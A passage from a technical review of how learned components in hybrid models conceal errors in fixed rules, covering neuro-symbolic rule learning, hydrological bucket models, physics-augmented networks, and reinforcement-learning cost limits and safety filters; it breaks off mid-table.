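
If a fixed rule forces the network to compensate, one remedy is to let training revise the rule too. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2022) presents NSIL, a system that does this. In each round, the network trains for one pass through the data using the current rule. The system then calculates how often it fails on each label and uses those failure rates to decide which parts of the rule to keep.

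In their worked example, a wrong rule gives the label 3 to three digit pairs, (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The system is wrong on 95% of the examples with that label. It divides the 95 equally among the three pairs, so each gets a weight of 31.67 against it. But the network reads (1, 2) in these examples with 75% confidence, which cancels the weight against that pair and adds 75 in its favour. In the next round, these weights strongly push the rule learner to keep 1 + 2 = 3 and drop the other two.

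NSIL found the correct addition rule, and its network read single digits with 98.9% accuracy without training on digit labels. NSIL also found a more complicated rule that adds 9 to the second digit when the first is odd. Cunnington and colleagues helped it considerably by supplying the list of possible digits and the ingredients for the rules, such as addition, equality and evenness. For the more complicated rule, a larger set of ingredients raised the time needed from about 8 minutes to 16 hours.

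The failure rates help only while the wrong rule still causes failures. Suppose the network has adapted to the adder that adds 2 too much. It classifies 1 and 2 as 0 and 1, the rule returns 3, and the failure rate is zero. NSIL's formula would then give a high weight to the claim that 0 and 1 make 3, which favors keeping the wrong rule. NSIL is probably less prone to this than most systems, because the network trains for only one pass through the data before the rule can change, and the rule learner is biased toward shorter rules.

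*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) uses a simpler filter. A language model and a set of rules jointly predict how an environment will change. The system proposes new rules based on the language model's errors on a development set, and accepts only those that improve accuracy on that set. This should remove many bad rules, but it could also reject a good one. For example, the corrected adder would fail this test if the network had already adapted to the faulty adder.

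Learning both parts together also makes many more wrong solutions possible. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem for counting shortcuts to systems that learn their rules. In their main task, the system must determine whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. For a version with a small range of digits, they count 64 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the system learns it.

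Much of the increase comes from parts of the rule that the system never uses. With the four digits 0 to 3, the rule is a table with 16 entries, one for each pair. A network that reports every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 uses only four of these entries. The other 12 can each take either value, so 2¹² = 4,096 tables fit this one way of reading the digits.

In the experiments, most of the systems that learned a rule recovered both the digits and the rule on plain addition. On the odd-or-even task, DeepProbLog with the correct fixed rule had an F1 score of 0.99 for answers and 0.43 for digits. A version that learned the rule also scored 0.99 for answers but only 0.07 for digits, and its rule scored 0.50 when given the true digits.

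Bortolotti and colleagues trained one system without any pairs in which an even digit came before an odd one. Its F1 score was 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. One shortcut that would produce this result is to replace even digits with 0 and odd digits with 1, then subtract the second from the first. An odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which the system never saw in training. Adding labels for all the digits raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. Also training the rule directly on the true digits raised it to 0.97.

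Letting the rules change therefore seems to help when something besides the final answer limits the choice of rule, such as a short list of parts to build it from or direct examples of the rule. Otherwise, the error can end up in either the rules or the learned component.

### Deleted and injected axioms

A softer approach keeps the written rules but only penalizes violations. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) applies this approach to an ontology, a set of statements, or *axioms*, about how concepts relate. An axiom might say that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. A hard axiom deletes every reading that violates it, while a soft axiom multiplies the weight of such a reading by a factor below one.

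One experiment used digit addition with the smaller digit always on the left. The sum is the same in either order, so a network trained only on sums can swap the two digits. Adding soft axioms that penalized readings with the larger digit on the left raised the network's digit F1 score from 0.260, with only other axioms in place, to 0.498. With no axioms, it was 0.222. The score for sums stayed between 0.986 and 0.988, so someone who checked only the sums would not notice that the most useful axioms were missing.

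Song and Hoehndorf then damaged the ontology on purpose. They used both the axioms and the network to choose the digits, and the score was 0.915 with the full ontology. When they deleted axioms at random, the score declined gradually. When they instead added an axiom that favoured a shortcut, the chosen digits shifted towards the shortcut as they increased the axiom's weight. They call this the main failure mode of soft axioms.

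The training objective helps explain why the system doesn't correct a bad axiom by itself. It divides the total weight of the readings that give the right label by the total weight of all readings. Once the network is certain of one reading that gives the right label, both totals contain only that reading, and the ratio is 1 whatever the penalty. The axioms can influence training while the network is undecided, but afterwards the network can get a perfect score however much it disagrees with the ontology.

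Hard axioms can fail more visibly. If a wrong axiom requires a traffic light to be red or green, it rules out every scene where the light is neither. Any label that depends on such a scene then has zero probability, and examples with that label provide no useful training signal.

But a system with wrong hard axioms can still predict labels accurately. In another of their tasks, the input is three handwritten bits a, b and d, and the label is 1 if a and b are both 1 or if d is 0. The axioms allow only three of the eight combinations, although 20% of the training examples used one of the other five. A system that enforced these axioms as hard rules still got 99.97% of the labels right. The allowed combinations included both labels, since 000 gives 1 and 001 gives 0. The system's concept F1 score was 0.520, compared with 0.775 for DeepProbLog and 0.780 for the system with soft axioms. The false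 axioms may not explain the whole difference, because those last two systems' scores varied widely between runs, and an ensemble that did not enforce the axioms as hard rules scored 0.521.

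## A river-flow model with a deliberately absurd structure

A person can check the true reading of a handwritten digit or a leaf's edge, but many scientific models have nothing similar to check. Hydrologists, for example, often describe a river basin as a few connected stores of water. Each store stands for many processes in the ground, so nobody can measure how quickly it drains. If a network sets the drainage rates, there are no known correct rates to compare them with.

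In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested how much error a network can hide in this situation. They replaced a standard river-basin model with one that made no physical sense, and trained the network on measured river flow, an independent signal.

### How the network controls the water stores

In the standard model, snow collects in one store until it melts. Rain and meltwater enter the soil, but any excess above a threshold goes to a fast-flow store. Some soil water evaporates, and the rest drains into two slower stores, one for interflow (water moving sideways through the ground) and one for baseflow (the groundwater that keeps a river running in dry weather). The river's flow is the total outflow from the fast-flow, interflow and baseflow stores.

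Eight parameters control the model, including the drainage rates. Hydrologists normally choose one set of values for a basin and keep it. In the hybrid version, an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from day to day, sets new values every day. Its inputs are rainfall, temperature, potential evaporation and 22 fixed features of the basin. The stores and the connections between them are the fixed rule. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues trained the network on flows in British rivers from 1980 to 1997 and tested it on 669 basins from 1998 to 2008.

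They also tried a much simpler fixed model, a single bucket that holds an amount of water S and releases S/k each day. It shows why daily parameters give a network so much control. If k is constant, the bucket releases the same fraction of its water every day. If the network can set k each day, it can produce a flow q by setting k = S/q. They allowed k to range from 1 to 500, so a bucket holding 100 mm of water (as a depth spread over the basin) could release anything from 0.2 mm to 100 mm in a day. The equation still holds every day, but it hardly restricts the flow. The network still has to work out the right q from the weather, as it would without a bucket.

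The absurd model, called "NonSense", has no fast-flow store and connects the others in the wrong order. Water enters the baseflow store first, then the interflow store, and finally the soil, before flowing into the river. This is roughly as if rain landed in the deep groundwater and rose through the soil.

### Scores with sound and absurd structures

Hydrologists often score flow predictions with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

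score = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared differences between the measured flow and its mean)

A perfect prediction scores 1. Predicting the river's mean flow every day scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. The table gives the median score across basins. The last column, on soil moisture, is a separate check of the hybrid models.

| Fixed structure | Score alone | Score with the network | Soil-moisture correlation with the network |
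|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense structure | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (network only) | – | 0.87 | – |

With the network's help, the nonsense structure beat the unaided standard model in 60% of the basins.

The standard model's lead over the nonsense structure was 0.25 without the network and 0.04 with it. If we treat the standard model as the right rule, the hidden share (the part of the gap that disappears after training) is 1 − 0.04/0.25, or 84%. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from the published medians.

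The same calculation for the single bucket gives 112%, because a deficit of 0.17 became a lead of 0.02. A share above 100% suggests something is wrong with the comparison. The standard model is itself a simplification, so it isn't really the right rule. The network alone scored 0.87, higher than any of the hybrids, so it can predict river flow well without any of these structures. The 84% is good evidence that flow scores barely distinguish a sensible structure from an absurd one, but much weaker evidence about how much the network had to correct.

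Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also checked whether dams and water transfers, which the standard model doesn't represent, explained its weaker performance. They repeated the comparison on 60 nearly natural basins that were large enough for daily data. The standard model alone still scored 0.76, while the hybrids scored 0.87 with the standard model, 0.88 with the bucket and 0.82 with the nonsense structure.

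They advise against using the accuracy of such hybrids to choose between theories of how a basin works. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) warns that building one fixed structure into a network may not improve predictions in a region where other processes dominate. The British results add the concern that predictions can stay good enough that nobody has a reason to question the structure.

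### Checking the soil moisture

People often defend hybrid models by saying that their internal variables have a physical meaning. The level of the soil store, for instance, should follow real soil moisture even though the network never trains on soil data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared that level with ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past conditions on land.

This check also failed to separate the models (see table). The nonsense structure reached a median correlation of 0.85, while the standard structure reached 0.86 both with and without a network.

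They attribute the similar results to the weather data. Soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, and all the models received both as inputs. Correlation is also a lenient test, because it measures whether rises and falls match in timing, not whether the amount of water is right. A soil store can therefore follow the seasons even if it is in the wrong place in the model. Groundwater levels might be a better test, because the nonsense structure sends rain to the baseflow store first, whereas real groundwater usually responds late to rain.

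### What the network could not offset

The network could change how quickly water moved, but it couldn't create or destroy any. Water that entered the fixed model had to stay in a store, evaporate or flow into the river. With the standard model, the hybrid scored below zero in 44 of the 669 basins, compared with 3 for the network alone.

These failures probably come from bad input data rather than a bad structure. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspected the data because 37 of the 44 basins were also the worst ones for the standard model without a network. If rainfall records are too low, for example, a network on its own can learn to predict more flow than the recorded rain would allow, but the hybrid can't because it has to conserve the recorded water. The fixed rule was right in these basins, and the low scores made the probable input errors visible.

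The single bucket gave the network more freedom. One of its two parameters multiplied evaporation by a factor between 0 and 1.5, so the network could remove some surplus water by increasing evaporation. This may partly explain why the bucket did slightly better than the standard model once each had a network.

The parameters also contained clues that the structure was nonsense. Training pushed the drainage times of the first two stores down to their lower limits, which reduced the delay before rain reached the river. Anyone who plotted the parameters would have noticed this. Wider limits might have raised the score further, so the 84% depends partly on the limits the researchers chose.

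Even with the standard model, some parameters changed in ways that are hard to explain physically. In one basin they rose and fell with the seasons, which is plausible, but in another they jumped from day to day. The network had raised the score in the second basin from 0.73 to 0.90, about four times the improvement in the first. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues think the jumps corrected for processes that the standard model lacks.

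### Entropy as a measure of the network's work

If a fixed structure were exactly right, constant parameters would be enough, so large daily changes suggest that the network is making up for something. Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, turned this idea into a measurement. They used entropy, which describes how widely the values of a quantity are spread. For a quantity x with probability density p(x), it is

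H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

Suppose a parameter is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If it takes all values equally often, H is 0. If its values are spread evenly over a range of width 0.1, H is log 0.1, or about −2.3. A width of 0.01 gives −4.6, and a constant parameter gives minus infinity. A more negative number means less variation. The researchers estimate H from the distances between each day's values and the most similar values on other days.

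They first tested the method on an artificial river whose true equations they knew. Its single store held an amount of water S, which depended on real British rainfall and evaporation data, and released S^1.2/24 each day. They calculated the flow from these equations without adding noise, then trained the same network with several different fixed structures. The fit was practically perfect every time, so the score alone couldn't identify the right structure.

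They first measured the entropy of the parameters, which gave misleading results. One structure contained the true equations plus an unnecessary threshold, which the network set to almost exactly zero. This structure had lower parameter entropy than the true one because the entropies of independent quantities add, so an extra parameter that stays within a range of 0.01 lowers the total by 4.6, even if it is useless.

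They therefore measured the LSTM's *hidden states* instead, which are the internal numbers the network carries from one day to the next. Every network in the test had ten of them, all between −1 and 1, so their entropies were comparable. The network without any fixed structure was the reference.

| Fixed structure in the artificial test | Parameters after training | Hidden-state entropy compared with the network alone |
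|---|---|---|
| True store | Almost constant, at the true values | Lower |
| True store with an unneeded threshold | Almost constant, with the threshold near zero | Lower |
| One store with a linear outflow and an overflow limit | Changing with the flow | Higher |
| Two stores with linear outflows | Changing with the flow | Highest of the four |

This result is encouraging. The network found the correct constants and kept them fixed when the true equations were available. When they weren't, the measurement revealed compensation that did not show in the score at all.

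For the British rivers, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues retrained the models from the earlier study, this time with 64 hidden states each. The network alone had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 basins, so adding a fixed structure usually made the network's task harder. The median entropy was −151.2 for the network alone, −128.2 with the nonsense structure, −113.1 with the standard model and −111.0 with the single bucket. The standard model had the lowest entropy in only 8 basins.

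By this measure, the absurd structure usually needed less correction than the sensible one. To find out why, the researchers examined how the network used the stores.

### How the network bypassed parts of the model

In one basin, the nonsense structure had the lowest entropy of all the models, including the network alone. Its soil store's capacity, fixed at 398.6 mm without the network, averaged 83.5 mm with it and closely followed the amount of water in the store. The model releases any water above the capacity immediately, so new water passed almost straight through. The network also adjusted the baseflow store's drainage so that the store's level stayed nearly constant, which left the store largely unused. The remaining structure worked much like a single bucket with a delay.

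The code still contained the equations for all three stores, and they still conserved water. But the structure a hydrologist would see in a diagram of the model no longer produced the flow.

The same thing happened to the standard model in that basin. The network left the baseflow store unused and sent most of the water through the fast-flow store. This wasn't visible in the flow curves, which looked similar with and without the network. *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?* (Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as overwriting the structure "silently", although the paper's method can detect it.

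Low entropy can therefore mean that a structure suits the river, or that the network can easily bypass it. To tell which, one has to plot the parameters and the water levels. The parameters stay nearly constant when the structure is useful, as in the artificial test, but show odd patterns when the network bypasses it, such as a soil capacity that follows the soil's water level. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues see some promise in such bypassing, because a network that bypasses two stores may reveal a simpler model that fits the river better.

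Entropy also doesn't measure how much of an error the network removes. One experiment let the network change only one of the standard model's eight parameters. The score was only slightly better than with fixed parameters, yet the entropy was much higher than when the network controlled all eight. The network was more active even though it improved the score less. Restricting what the network can adjust leaves more of the error in the score, which is useful for anyone who wants errors to remain visible.

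Comparisons are fair only if the networks are the same size and predict about equally well. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that they don't predict equally well across the full set of British rivers. In the 2024 study, the nonsense structure had the lowest median score of the three hybrids. A network that corrects less may also have lower entropy, which could make the nonsense structure look better than it is. Real measurements also add variation that the noise-free test did not include.

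In another arrangement, the researchers ran each fixed model first, then gave its predictions and water levels to the network as extra inputs. The nonsense model's output lowered the network's entropy in almost 80% of the basins. The model apparently processed the rainfall into a form the network could use more easily, which is no evidence that it was physically right.

### Keeping the learned correction small

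Entropy measures the network's activity after ordinary training. Another approach trains the network to correct as little as possible, so the size of the remaining correction gives an idea of how much the equations leave out.

Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, developed a method of this kind called APHYNITY. It describes the rate of change of a system as F = Fₚ + Fₐ, where Fₚ is a physical equation with adjustable coefficients and Fₐ is a neural network. As in the toy example with an adjustable rule ax, many combinations fit the data equally well. APHYNITY chooses the one with the smallest correction:

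minimise ‖Fₐ‖, provided that Fₚ + Fₐ reproduces the observed motion.

The norm ‖Fₐ‖ is the size of the correction, calculated from its squared values across the training data. A simple penalty on the correction would make the system less accurate, as it did in the toy example. APHYNITY mostly avoids this by minimising ‖Fₐ‖ + λ × (prediction error) and raising λ after each round by an amount proportional to the remaining error, so prediction error gets more weight the longer it persists.

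Yin and colleagues proved that there is exactly one smallest correction if every possible motion has exactly one closest equation among the allowed physical equations. The method is then like dropping a perpendicular from a point to a line. The point where the perpendicular meets the line is the best physical equation, and the length of the perpendicular is the size of the correction.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum with friction. With the complete equation, the norm was 8.5. It rose to 132 when they left out friction, and to 623 when they specified only that the motion conserves energy and let a second network learn the rest. (Their results table labels these values as squared norms.) Even with the exact equation and its true coefficients, the norm was 2.3 rather than zero, partly because the data were slightly noisy. They conclude that the norm is a good indication of how imperfect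 the physical model is.

The gap between 8.5 and the other two values supports this, but the order of the other two doesn't. The frictionless pendulum conserves energy, so a method that can use any energy-conserving equation could use that one, and its smallest possible correction can't be larger than 132. Its value of 623 therefore can't be the true minimum. That version also predicted the motion much less accurately, so the high value probably reflects difficult training more than worse physics.

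A small correction can mislead too, because a correction's size is informative only if the complete system fits the data. In one comparison, Yin and colleagues modelled damped waves with an equation that left out the damping, and trained the system on estimated rates of change instead of whole trajectories. The correction's size was only 0.00024, against 71 with their own method, but the predictions were far worse, and the error in the wave speed was 12.1% instead of 0.31%. The correction was small because the network had failed to learn the missing damping.

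The smallest correction also may not give the right coefficients, because the result depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the truth is y = 2x + x² and the rule is ax. If the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the mean squared correction is smallest at a = 2.75, because a steeper line can account for part of the curve. If they are spread evenly from −1 to 1, it is smallest at a = 2, because x² is symmetric and no line through the origin can account for any of it.

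This problem affects an example that Yin and colleagues work out by hand. The true coefficient of their damped pendulum is 2, and they state that minimising the correction recovers it. This is true if the angle and the velocity are uncorrelated in the data, but they are correlated along the single decaying swing in the example. Minimising the squared correction over the whole swing gives −2/3, a value the model doesn't allow.

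The method still helped a lot in their simulations. Fitting the frictionless equation alone gave an error of 13.2% in the pendulum's period, and adding the smallest correction reduced it to 4.0%. For a chemical reaction model without its reaction terms, the average error in the coefficients fell from 67.6% to 2.3%.

Some developers use a simpler precaution. *Hybrid System Identification of Electric Freight Transition Dynamics* (2026) describes fitting the physical coefficients first, freezing them, and then adding a network whose final layer starts at zero. This is meant to limit the network to what the physics can't explain. But a correction that starts at zero can still grow large, as it did in the example with 3x.

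### When the network can imitate the equation

Measuring the size of a correction works best when the network adds something to the equation. If the network multiplies part of it, a wrong coefficient may be impossible to detect from the fit. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, give a clear example from ecology. Soil and plants release more carbon dioxide in warm weather, and a common equation for this is

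respiration = base rate × Q^((T − T₀)/10)

where T is the temperature, T₀ is a reference temperature and Q is the factor by which respiration rises for every 10 degrees of warming. Suppose a network supplies the base rate and T is one of its inputs. For any positive number c, the network can multiply its output by c^((T − T₀)/10), and Q can change to Q/c. The two changes cancel, so every positive value of Q gives the same predictions.

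Cohrs and colleagues generated data with a true Q of 1.5. When the network's inputs included temperature, the average estimates were between 2.1 and 2.3, and more data hardly reduced their spread. The starting value and the training method kept the estimates within a band that didn't cover all the values that would fit, and someone could easily mistake that band for a real finding. Without temperature as an input, the estimates approached 1.5 with more data.

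They also propose a remedy. One model predicts the logarithm of respiration and another predicts temperature, both from background variables such as the season. They then subtract these predictions from the data and estimate Q from the relation between the two sets of residuals. On real measurements from an Austrian site, this gave about 1.41, in line with an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1. Ordinary hybrid training gave an average of about 2.8 with temperature as a network input and 1.3 without it. Choosing the wrong background variables could still bias the result.

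General mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to such systems. Ye and colleagues point out that many known results require an extra observed label for each example. It isn't clear what that label would be for a physical system with unknown, continuously varying parameters.

Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, approach the problem from the other direction. They want a correction that is too limited to conceal wrong physics, and they propose two conditions for a given test input:

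- The product of the correction and the physical model's output averages to zero over time, whatever the settings of either part. If the physical model is right, the best fit then has no correction.
- The product of the correction and the change in the physical output caused by adjusting a coefficient also averages to zero. Adding the correction then doesn't change which coefficients fit best.

The term x² had this relation to the line ax when the inputs ran from −1 to 1. Kuang and Lin create the same relation for a pendulum by using frequencies. If the torque on the pendulum is a sine wave, their simplified linear equation always responds at the frequency of that wave. They limit the correction to odd multiples of that frequency, starting at three times, so it can't imitate the equation.

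Kuang and Lin then tried the system on a simulated pendulum. With moderate torque, the simplified equation was fairly accurate, and the correction reduced the error on new data from 12.45% to 6.25%. With strong torque, the pendulum swung over the top, which the equation can't describe, and the error fell only from 88.76% to 81.83%. They call this failure "a good thing", because a more flexible network might have matched the data and hidden the fact that the equation no longer applied.

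Their guarantee covers only sine-wave inputs, but they trained and tested the correction with irregular torque. The strong-torque result is therefore a demonstration that doesn't follow from the proof. The moderate case also shows that the correction can hide the part of an error that appears at the correction's own frequencies. The method is probably most useful when people know in advance what the physical part should explain and would accept an inaccurate system to get a clear warning.

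### Extreme floods

A hidden structural error might also appear in rare conditions, because the network has seen few examples from which to learn a correction. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrid models with an LSTM and with traditional models on extreme events. The hybrids performed much like the LSTM in most cases, but had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones and could produce higher peak flows.

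This is mild evidence that a fixed structure can help when data are scarce, but not that the structure has to be correct. A single bucket also has to store or release all the rain that doesn't evaporate, so it might produce high peaks just as well. Running the nonsense structure on the same floods would test this more directly. If its score fell much further than the standard model's, extreme events would reveal an error that years of ordinary weather had mostly hidden.

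## Cost limits and safety filters in reinforcement learning

The networks in the river models were trained on measured flow, which gave them a real-world target even when the fixed structure was wrong. A reinforcement-learning agent often has no such measurement for its safety rules. The code that calculates a cost or labels an action unsafe may be the only source of information about danger during training, so a mistake in that code can directly affect the agent's behaviour.

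Developers often add safety rules either by setting a limit on a cost and letting training balance that cost against the reward, or by putting a filter between the agent and the world to stop unsafe actions.

### A limit on the expected cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, actions have a cost as well as a reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. A common method turns the limit into a price by maximising

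reward − λ × (cost − limit)

where λ is a number called the *multiplier*. The algorithm raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is under the limit. Training settles when the cost is exactly at the limit, or when λ has fallen to zero because the agent stays under the limit anyway.

A limit on expected cost can fail to prevent harm even when the code is right. It permits rare catastrophes if the average cost is low enough, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. The average also depends on the situation. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence* that a robot that keeps to its limit against the opponents it met in training may exceed it against a new one.

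Suppose a machine runs at speed v and earns a reward of v − v²/2 per hour. It emits v grams of a pollutant per hour, and the limit is 0.3 grams per hour. The programmer mistakenly measures emissions over half an hour, so the code compares v/2 with 0.3.

With the right code, training maximises v − v²/2 − λ(v − 0.3). The best speed for a given λ is 1 − λ, and the cost meets the limit at v = 0.3, where λ = 0.7. With the wrong code, the best speed is 1 − λ/2, and the coded cost meets the limit at v = 0.6, where λ = 0.8.

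Training reaches this point step by step. With λ at zero, the machine runs at speed 1 and the coded cost is 0.5, which is 0.2 over the limit of 0.3. If each update adds the excess to λ, the first raises λ to 0.2 and lowers the speed to 0.9. The second raises λ to 0.35 and lowers the speed to 0.825. The updates shrink as the coded cost approaches the limit.

The machine emits 0.6 grams per hour, twice the allowed amount, but the final report looks excellent. The recorded cost of 0.3 meets the limit, and the reward is 0.42, compared with 0.255 under the correct code.

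This is compliance, because the agent follows the limit exactly as the programmer coded it. The reward depends only on speed, and the only cost used in training is v/2, so the agent gets no information about the real emissions. Longer training would just bring the speed closer to 0.6.

The multiplier doesn't reveal the mistake either. It is 0.8 instead of 0.7, but nobody would know the correct value without solving the correct problem. The multiplier measures how much reward the system would gain from a slightly looser limit, so its normal size depends on the task and on the units of reward and cost.

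The multiplier λ also doesn't grow steadily with the error. If the code recorded three sevenths of the true cost, training would settle at v = 0.7 with λ = 0.7. The correct code gives the same multiplier, but here the emissions are more than twice the limit. If the code recorded 30% of the true cost or less, the machine would run at speed 1 and λ would be zero. A multiplier of zero is a useful clue that the limit isn't restricting anything, but a correct cost with a generous limit would also give zero.

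A mistake that makes the rule too strict is easier to notice. If the code doubled the cost, the machine would run at 0.15 and earn only about 0.14. People usually watch the reward, so they may notice when a strict rule lowers it, but when a lax rule raises it, the result looks like good engineering. A developer who trains several versions and keeps the one with the highest reward would tend to select a version whose rule is too lax.

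The agent can also exploit this kind of error if it affects only some of the agent's options. Suppose there are two such machines with a joint limit of 0.6, and the code halves the emissions of the second machine only. With the correct code, training would set both machines to 0.3. With the wrong code, it slows the first to 0.28 and speeds up the second to 0.64. The recorded total is 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.6, but the true total is 0.92. The multiplier is 0.72, barely different from the correct 0.7, even though training has shifted production toward the machine whose emissions the code undercounts.

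In both versions, a separate emissions meter would expose the mistake at once.

### How a safety filter works

A cost limit influences the agent through training, whereas a safety filter acts on each decision. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical way to build a safety filter. Someone writes a simplified model of the environment, a property such as "the agent never enters lava", and a threshold for acceptable risk. Software then calculates, for each action in each situation, the probability of breaking the property if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The filter treats an action as unsafe if this probability is above the threshold.

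A filter can apply the result in several ways.

- *Blocking*: the agent can choose only from the safe actions. If there are none, the filter allows the least risky ones.
- *Replacing*: the agent chooses freely, and the filter swaps an unsafe choice for a fallback, such as braking.
- *Projecting*: the filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. This suits continuous actions, such as the thrust of a rotor.

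The filter has to look ahead, because an accident can become unavoidable well before it happens. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a chain of states that leads to disaster whatever the agent does. A filter that blocks only the last action before the disaster is useless in such a chain, because the mistake was entering it.

People can therefore make mistakes in the model, the property, the threshold, the number of steps the filter looks ahead, or the code that translates the agent's observations into the model's terms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) says the main downside of the approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

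When a filter changes an action, the developers must also decide whether the learner trains on the action it proposed or on the filter's replacement. Suppose a robot near a wall proposes to speed up, and the filter brakes instead. The robot stops safely, so the training data contains no crash whichever action is recorded. If the data records the proposed action, speeding up looks as good as braking, while recording the replacement teaches the agent that braking works but nothing about speeding up.

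Which action to record depends partly on the learning algorithm. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms have to record the proposed action because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from other sources of behaviour, so they can use either action.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses what different training objectives lead to in the long run. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest reward adapt to the filter, and can learn to steer towards situations where it interferes less. Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action and picks the best one. It ends up with the policy that would be best without the filter, because its estimates assume that the agent can carry out whichever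 action it chooses next.

This may not avoid dependence on the filter in practice, because Q-learning's usual guarantee holds only if the agent tries every action repeatedly in every situation. A filter that always blocks an action makes that impossible, so the agent's estimate of the action's value may never improve on its initial guess.

### Whether the filter or the policy hides the flaw

Good test results from a policy with a safety filter can hide a fault in either one. The policy may be dangerous while a correct filter stops its mistakes, or the filter may be faulty while the policy avoids the situations where the filter would fail. In the second case, a learned component hides an error in a hard-coded rule, but most experiments so far have studied the first.

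A simple case of the second is a warehouse robot that can take a short aisle in 10 seconds or a long one in 14. The short aisle has a patch of oil that is missing from the filter's map, and the robot falls on 20% of its trips there. The reward is −1 per second and −100 for a fall, so the average reward for a trip is −10 − 20 = −30 through the short aisle and −14 through the long one. The robot therefore learns to take the long aisle. The tests record no falls, so the filter seems to work. But falls begin if someone closes the long aisle or installs the same filter on a new robot.

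The robot compensates because training penalizes falls independently of the filter. Suppose the developers had left falls out of the reward because they expected the filter to prevent them. The short aisle would then be worth −10 and the long one −14, so the robot would take the short aisle, where the oil is. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) make the related point in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can learn a safe policy only if its reward covers all the relevant safety constraints. A separate count would still reveal the falls, but they would stay hidden if the only safety report came from the filter, whose map doesn't show the oil.

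A filter can also be wrong by blocking safe actions. If it closed a safe short aisle, the robot would take 14 seconds per trip, and nobody would see that 10 was possible. Developers sometimes subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action, to encourage safer proposals. If the filter is too strict, the agent also learns from this penalty to stop attempting safe actions that the filter blocks. The filter then intervenes less and less, so the log records fewer of the interventions that might have revealed the mistake.

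### Removing the filter after training

The usual test for a flawed policy is to switch off the filter after training. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with various filters and learning algorithms, using ten random starting points for each combination, and tested every agent with and without its filter. They concluded that agents trained with a filter always risk becoming dependent on it. They also warned that much of the earlier evidence for such methods came from unfair comparisons. When they reproduced earlier studies and removed the inconsistencies, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

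Könighofer and colleagues tested whether agents come to depend on a safety filter in a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples before its opponent does or by cutting the opponent off. They trained a deep Q-learning agent for 270,000 steps with no filter, with a filter that blocked risky moves, or with the same filter plus a penalty of 100 for every blocked move. They then froze each policy and ran it for 1,000 games without a filter and 1,000 with one.

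| Training | Wins without a filter | Wins with a filter | Average reward without a filter | Average reward with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict filter | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict filter with penalties | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive filter with penalties | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

The agent trained without a filter was clearly the best in tests without one, but all four agents did about equally well when tested with a filter. The difference in wins between the first two rows fell from 172 to 7, so the filter hid about 96% of it. Each figure appears to come from a single trained policy, and the small differences in the filtered games may well be noise.

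The reward during training was also a misleading guide to which policy would play best without a filter. The agents with filters earned more throughout training because the filter kept them alive.

The penalties for blocked moves reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties are harder to learn from than a crash, because a blocked move may be several steps away from the collision it could cause. The results also show a practical limit of the theory that a filter shouldn't affect what Q-learning learns in the long run. This agent used a form of Q-learning, but the filter had removed the experience it needed to learn which moves were dangerous.

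Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a more extreme dependence in a simulated drone. The drone had to follow a figure-eight path while a projecting filter kept its position, speed and angle within limits. They trained five policies for each setting and tested them from 100 starting positions. The highest possible return (total reward) was 250. The correction penalty in the table is the weight on the size of the filter's corrections.

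| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
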